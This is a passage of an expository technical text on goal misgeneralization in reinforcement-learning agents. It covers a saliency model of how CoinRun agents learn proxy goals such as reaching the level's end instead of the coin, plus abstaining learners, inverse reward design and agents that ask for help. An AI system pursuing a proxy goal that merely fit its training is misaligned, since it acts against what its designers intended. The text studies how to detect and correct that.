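To explain these results, Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with only ten numbers, $w$, one for each feature of the objects. Let $\phi$ list an object's features as zeros and ones. The agent's value for the object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where $S$ is a *saliency matrix* that controls how quickly it comes to value each feature. When only that object is present, the agent reaches it with probability

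$$P=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

Simulated training adjusts $w$ to increase $J=P+\tau h(P)$, where $h(P)=-P\log P-(1-P)\log(1-P)$ is the entropy of the choice. The second term rewards some randomness, and $\tau$ sets how much. The derivative follows in three steps:

1. Differentiating $J$ with respect to $P$ gives $1+\tau\log\frac{1-P}{P}$. Since $\frac{1-P}{P}=e^{-v}$, this equals $1-\tau v$.
2. The derivative of $P$ with respect to $v$ is $P(1-P)$.
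3. The gradient of $v$ with respect to $w$ is $S^T\phi$.

Multiplying them gives

$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,P(1-P)\,S^T\phi$$

Every update therefore moves $w$ along the same direction, $S^T\phi$, and the updates stop when $v=1/\tau$. If training starts from $w_0$ and runs until it stops, the result is

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi$$

The equation $\phi\cdot Sw=1/\tau$ describes a hyperplane, the set of all weights that give the trained object the value $1/\tau$. It is the counterpart of the line $w_c+w_e=1$ in the linear model of CoinRun. Training projects the initial weights onto this hyperplane, moving them to its closest point, so the initial weights and the saliences determine which of the consistent goals the agent learns.

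Suppose two features always occur together in training, with saliences of 2 and 1, and training starts from $w_0=0$. Then $\phi=(1,1)$, $S^T\phi=(2,1)$ and $\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2=5$, so $w=\frac{1}{5\tau}(2,1)$. The values of the two features are the entries of $Sw=\frac{1}{5\tau}(4,1)$. The trained goal therefore gives an object with only the first feature 4/5 of the value it gives an object with both, and an object with only the second feature 1/5. A feature's share grows with the square of its salience, so a salience ratio of 3 to 1 would give shares of 9/10 and 1/10. The rewards do not determine this split, as the null space showed.

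The same rule reproduces the effects of training history. If red, diamond and cross have equal saliences, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1/2 each, in units of $1/\tau$. When training moves on to a red cross, the cross has no value yet but red already supplies 1/2, so the agent needs only another 1/2, which red and cross share equally.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
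|---|---|---|---|
| red cross only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After the second stage, red is stronger, the diamond has kept its value, and the cross has gained only half of what it would have gained alone. Reversing the order of the stages changes the values of the two shapes.

In the model, further training on the intended goal alone does not remove a proxy the agent has already learned. Suppose the end of the level is the feature with salience 2 and the coin the one with salience 1, and the agent has learned to value them at 4/5 and 1/5. Further training on coins alone raises the coin's value to 1 but leaves the end's value at 4/5. Lowering the end's value requires levels where the end is present but reaching it earns nothing. Distractors have this effect in Brown and Young's model because they make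 the gradient also push $w$ away from their features.

They fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents. Part of the fitted model measures how similarly the network treats two objects, and this part can account for the exceptions to the shape rule. Starting from $w_0=0$, the fitted similarities give the cross shape 67% of the value of a red cross, and the diamond shape 44% of the value of a red diamond.

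They scored the predictions with the *KL divergence*, which measures how far predicted choices are from observed ones and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| all three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| last stage of training only | 0.204 |
| all stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| full model | 0.151 |
| scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

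The last row is a lower limit on the error of any model that gives each agent a fixed score for each object. The full model's error is much closer to this limit than the error from guessing, and earlier stages of training clearly matter. Their order matters little on average, although it had visible effects for goals that shared a feature. Brown and Young think their model may not yet capture these effects fully. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

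These experiments used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. Each agent was trained with a single random seed, though the many related combinations of goals partly make up for this. The preference for shape probably comes from the convolutional networks, which are known to favour it. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may fail for goals that don't divide as clearly into features.

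## Learners that act only where consistent goals agree

Training normally produces one policy, even when many goals fit the data. A learner can instead keep all the goals that fit, act only where they agree on the action, and decline to choose elsewhere. Its usefulness depends mostly on how often it has to decline.

### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a model of learning that forbids wrong answers and limits admissions of ignorance. They call it KWIK, after the title. An adversary picks a target function from a class $H$ that the learner knows, then supplies inputs one at a time in any order. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or replies "I don't know", written $\bot$. It must meet two conditions:

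1. Every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$.
2. The number of $\bot$ replies must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

The learner sees the true value only after it replies $\bot$. The model assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs, which suits agents, because an agent's actions affect which inputs it sees next.

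The simplest KWIK method is *memorization*. The learner replies $\bot$ the first time it meets each input and repeats the stored answer after that, so it replies $\bot$ at most $|X|$ times for $|X|$ possible inputs. *Enumeration* keeps the version space and answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree. When they disagree, which is where CAL would ask for a label, it replies $\bot$. The learner then sees the true value, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so it replies $\bot$ at most $|H|-1$ times. Li and colleagues compare the two methods using the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups on any night, so memorization may reply $\bot$ up to 1,024 times. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration does so at most 89 times.

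In the coin example, enumeration needs at most 2 such replies once only "coin", "end" and "coin at the end" remain. Starting from all 49 hypotheses, it needs at most 48, while memorization needs at most 18, one for each outcome. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses makes at most 5 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them, but it doesn't indicate when it is guessing. When the last three hypotheses remain and the intended goal is "coin", this learner is wrong about a coin in the middle of the level, because the other two hypotheses assign it no reward.

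For exact linear functions of $d$ features, the learner outputs $\bot$ at most $d$ times. It predicts when the new feature vector lies in the span of those it has seen, as in the linear reward models. Otherwise it outputs $\bot$, and the new vector raises the rank of the seen vectors by one. That rank cannot exceed $d$. With only the coin and end features, the learner outputs $\bot$ at most twice.

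Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this approach with an agent that must find the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is an unknown weighted sum of three known numbers. After taking the middle route, which costs 13, an ordinary learner might settle on equal weights, estimate 14 for each of the other routes, and take the middle route forever. A KWIK learner can work out that the bottom route costs exactly 14, whatever the weights are, but that the cost of the top route can't yet be determined. It tries the top route and finds that it costs 12.

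A learner must reply $\bot$ many more times when its observations are noisy. If a reward arrives with some unknown probability, estimating that probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 replies of $\bot$ by the paper's formula, compared with one if the learner could observe the probability exactly. For noisy linear functions, the bound on the number of $\bot$ replies rises from $d$ to the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

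The model came out of work on exploration, where not knowing something is a reason to investigate it. The Rmax algorithm assumes that anything unknown carries the highest possible reward, so the agent goes there and finds out what happens. This works well in a game that restarts after every attempt. But if a new situation would be disastrous under some of the consistent goals, it is safer to treat $\bot$ as a reason to stop or ask.

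### The price of never being wrong

Some classes that can be learned with few mistakes can take exponentially many replies of $\bot$ to learn without any. Suppose exactly one of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits earns a reward. A learner that always predicts "no reward" makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the rewarded string. A learner that may never err has to reply $\bot$ to every new string until it has seen the rewarded one or all but one of the others, which can take $2^n-1$ replies. With 20 bits, that is over a million. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, describe the same problem as a combination lock that an agent might spend $2^n$ steps trying to open but a teacher can open in one demonstration. For conjunctions of $n$ yes-or-no attributes, Li and colleagues give figures of $n+1$ mistakes for a learner that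 guesses and on the order of $2^{n/2}$ replies of $\bot$ for one that doesn't.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing even one mistake helps enormously. Their learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses are in the minority on each input. If the minority is smaller than $\sqrt{|H|}$, it goes with the majority, and otherwise it replies $\bot$. Each $\bot$ then removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses, so there can be at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them before the first mistake. The mistake itself leaves fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses, and enumeration can finish from there. The total is at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$. With $k$ mistakes allowed, the bound is

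$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

For a class of a million hypotheses, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Most replies of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 (majority vote) |

When the hypotheses are goals, the one mistake the rule permits may be a serious one. The rule also depends on how hypotheses are counted, so weighting them by simplicity, for instance, can turn a minority into a majority without new evidence.

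Sayedi and colleagues give another method, whose only mistakes are false alarms. Suppose an outcome is harmful if it has at least one of an unknown subset of $n$ features. The learner sorts features into harmful, harmless and undecided. It predicts harm if an outcome has a known harmful feature or at least two undecided ones. It replies $\bot$ if there is exactly one undecided feature and no known harmful one. It never misses a harmful outcome, because it predicts "no harm" only if every feature present is known to be harmless. Each false alarm shows that at least two undecided features are harmless, and each $\bot$ settles one, so a learner that makes $M$ mistakes replies $\bot$ at most $n-2M$ times. With 40 features, there are at most 40 false alarms and $\bot$ replies combined. The method needs someone to point out the false alarms, since an agent that avoids a flagged outcome will not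 discover that it was harmless.

### Answering only outside the region of disagreement

An adversary that picks every input is a harsh assumption. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the milder case in which a learner trains on $m$ examples and then receives inputs from the same distribution, with no further labels. A *selective classifier* may abstain on some inputs. Its *answer rate* is the probability that it doesn't. (El-Yaniv and Wiener call this coverage, which elsewhere means how much of the range of situations training includes.)

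Their *consistent selective strategy* answers on exactly the inputs outside $\mathrm{DIS}(V)$, the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree. If the class contains the true hypothesis and the labels are right, the strategy never errs. No strategy guaranteed never to err can answer more often, because it would have to answer on some input where two remaining hypotheses differ, and the one it contradicted might be true.

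For a finite class, the answer rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\Big((\ln2)\min\{|H|,|X|\}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

In the coin example, $|X|=18$, so after 1,000 training outcomes the learner answers at least 98.4% of the time, with 95% confidence, provided the distribution stays the same. When all 18 outcomes become equally likely and 44% of them fall in the region of disagreement, the answer rate drops to 56%. The learner still makes no errors, because that guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution. An ordinary learner would keep answering in new situations and be wrong.

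The answer rate can also fall to zero, even with no change in the distribution. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the points lie on two arcs in a plane that bulge towards each other, positive on the right and negative on the left, and the hypotheses are straight lines. The lines that fit the data all agree inside the polygon whose corners are the positive training points. But a new point on the right arc falls between two corners, just outside the polygon, and some consistent line separates it from the positive training points. The learner therefore abstains on almost every new point, however many it has seen, while a learner that picked any consistent line would soon be right nearly always. But if the points come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the answer rate of linear classifiers approaches 1 as the data grow.

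An agent may have to abstain less often than a learner that predicts rewards, because it only needs the goals to agree on the best action. If the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level, a learner that considers both "get the coin" and "reach the end" possible goals could run by itself except near the coin, where it would need help.

### Acting and being corrected

An agent cannot always stop to ask, so *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets it act every time and limits how often it can be wrong. A person has a lasting reward function $\theta_\star$ that the agent doesn't know, and each task adds a reward $R$ that it does know. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward completing a parking manoeuvre and $\theta_\star$ might cover courtesy to other drivers. Nobody controls which tasks come up. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and if it falls short of the best policy by more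 than $\varepsilon$, the person demonstrates that best policy.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid that is sure to contain $\theta_\star$ and acts as though the centre $c$ were the true reward. Let $x$ be the vector that records how much time its policy spends in each state, and let $x^\star$ be the same for the person's policy. Each correction then works as follows:

1. The agent chose its policy because it looked at least as good under $c$, so $(c+R)\cdot(x^\star-x)\le0$.
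2. The person objected, so $(\theta_\star+R)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon$.
3. Subtracting removes $R$ and leaves $(\theta_\star-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon$. The true reward therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre.
4. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

Suppose the reward has two features, the coin and the end of the level, each with a weight between −1 and 1. The first ellipsoid is a circle centred on weights of (0, 0), where all policies tie. The agent runs to the end, and the person corrects it by demonstrating taking the coin instead. The agent then discards the half of the circle where the end is worth more than the coin. The new ellipse has 77% of the old area, and its centre is (1/3, −1/3), with the coin's weight first. The agent now prefers the coin to the end, but it gives a coin at the end a value of 0, the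 same as standing still, so it may need another correction on an ordinary level.

No correction removes any reward function within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one (comparing them state by state), so the volume cannot shrink forever. With $d$ unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is 48 mistakes for two weights and about 1,060 for ten. In the worst case, any method must make at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. The guarantee limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them, and the agent gives no warning beforehand. The agent also needn't identify $\theta_\star$, because it never has to choose between goals that the tasks don't separate.

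The paper has a more realistic version in which the person watches single runs. When the agent takes a bad action, the person demonstrates from that state, because a demonstration from the start of the task might never reach it. Single runs are noisy, so the agent pools many corrections before each cut, and the bound grows to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

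The set of consistent goals can also come from a reward function that a designer has written down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a designer who builds a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. The written reward says nothing useful about lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. Their robot treats the written weights $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true weights $w^\star$. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

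$$P(\tilde w\mid w^\star)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^\star\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the features that the robot collects on average in training when it pursues $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for every candidate $w^\star$. Training has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written, and the evidence leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as it was before. As in a version space, rewards that produce the same behaviour in training stay equally credible, but each has a probability instead of being simply in or out.

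The robot then plans for the worst case among weights $w_i$ sampled from this distribution, choosing the path $\xi$ that solves

$$\max_\xi\min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step on dirt costs 1. The direct route has 4 dirt steps and 2 lava steps, and a detour has 9 dirt steps. Each lava step could be worth −10, 0 or 10, all equally likely. On average, the direct route is worth 6 and the detour 1, so a robot that maximized the average would drive through the lava. In the worst case, the direct route is worth −14, so a robot that maximized the worst case would take the detour. It would take the same detour around gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

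The agent is more cautious when the set of candidate goals is wider. In CoinRun, if the only candidates are "coin" and "end", a coin in the middle has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to fetch it. If the candidates are all the weights on the line $w_c+w_e=1$ with $w_c$ between −1 and 2, the worst-case reward is −1 and the agent avoids the coin.

Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidates' rewards, because adding a constant to one candidate's rewards can change which candidate looks worst even if its best policy stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points. If the starting state counts as 0 under every candidate, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure, which is sensible for a lawn robot but less so for a car on a motorway. Setting the zero at the average features seen in training worked best in their trials.

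In their experiments, the training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no marker for lava. All the methods did poorly when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

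### CoinRun agents with two goals, or with help

Standard CoinRun training leaves the agent with one policy and no record of the alternatives. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) kept alternatives when training image and text classifiers on data where a spurious feature predicted the label perfectly. Its method learned a small set of functions that all fit the data but differed from one another, then used a little extra data to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun in 2023. Their agent trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, recording images but receiving no rewards. From the two sets of images, their proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and taking the coin.

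A "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, took the coin in 65.42% of test levels, about six points more than the standard agent. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one. After 100,000 more steps of training on its own estimate of that reward, this agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels, so one bit of human feedback added about six more points. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so its learned reward or its skill must have fallen short. The method also had to see moved coins before it could propose the right alternative, which gave it an advantage over an agent that first meets them in deployment.

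Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested an agent that could ask for help at any step. The agent had trained on ordinary levels, and the helper was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. In the first tests, the agent asked when it was unsure of its next action, according to one of five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, it did better over 1,000 levels than it did without help. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin was in view. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked somewhat better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features. But asking at random moments worked as well as the best detector and clearly better than all five uncertainty measures.

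These results make sense if the network holds only one goal. An agent that heads for the wall is certain of its next move when it reaches a coin, so uncertainty about actions doesn't reveal that another goal fits its training equally well. To see how much better a policy for asking for help could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels, which a real designer couldn't do. Both outperformed even the helper playing alone. The one given the screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't, much as a learner holding both goals would. The one given only the first agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, which fits the earlier finding that the coin made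 no discernible difference to the critic.

In a larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They trained and tested over 2,600 of these policies in 19 environments, including simple grids, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent had no access to the expert or to the new tasks beforehand. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency was again among the strongest. When the researchers replaced the candidate policies with ones trained on the test tasks, performance rose substantially in 10 environments. Most of the methods only compare a single score with a threshold, which Danesh and colleagues think is too simple. Their CoinRun test levels differ from the training levels in difficulty, so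 the benchmark mainly tests whether agents ask for help when a task is beyond their skills, and is less useful for studying agents with a wrong goal.

### What the methods depend on

Every guarantee here assumes that the class contains the intended goal. Li and colleagues require the number of $\bot$ replies to stay bounded even when the class lacks that goal, but the predictions may then be wrong. The learner that described outcomes only by place and colour, for example, would be wrong without ever abstaining. Widening the class helps, but the learner then abstains more often. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the space of true rewards need not match the space of rewards a designer can write, so the robot can consider goals that nobody would know how to specify. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption and aim to match the best hypothesis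 in the class wherever the learner answers. But they define "best" on the training distribution, where "coin" and "end" are equally good.

The learner must also be able to compute with the set. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, points out that storing every member can take exponential memory. For linear classifiers, a learner can avoid this by using the same consistency check as CAL, or by sampling members at random to estimate how the set would vote. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning needs only one ellipsoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which they call a bottleneck even in small grids. For large neural networks, nobody has an exact test of whether all the consistent goals agree, and Armstrong and colleagues' two candidates are a tiny sample of the set.

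Learners that ask questions need someone to answer them, and Walsh and colleagues try to reduce the teacher's work. Their agent reports how much reward it expects, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if the teacher could earn clearly more. An agent that expects too much gets no demonstration, because it will learn from receiving less reward than it predicted. This depends on the agent still receiving rewards. A CoinRun agent that expects full reward for reaching the wall, deployed without rewards, would never discover its mistake or get a demonstration.

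In both CoinRun studies with experts, the helpers were programs that had mastered the test levels. Danesh and colleagues caution that real people are more variable and have biases. A helper like the engineer who can't see subtle flaws in code could remove the intended goal from the set of consistent goals with a single wrong answer.
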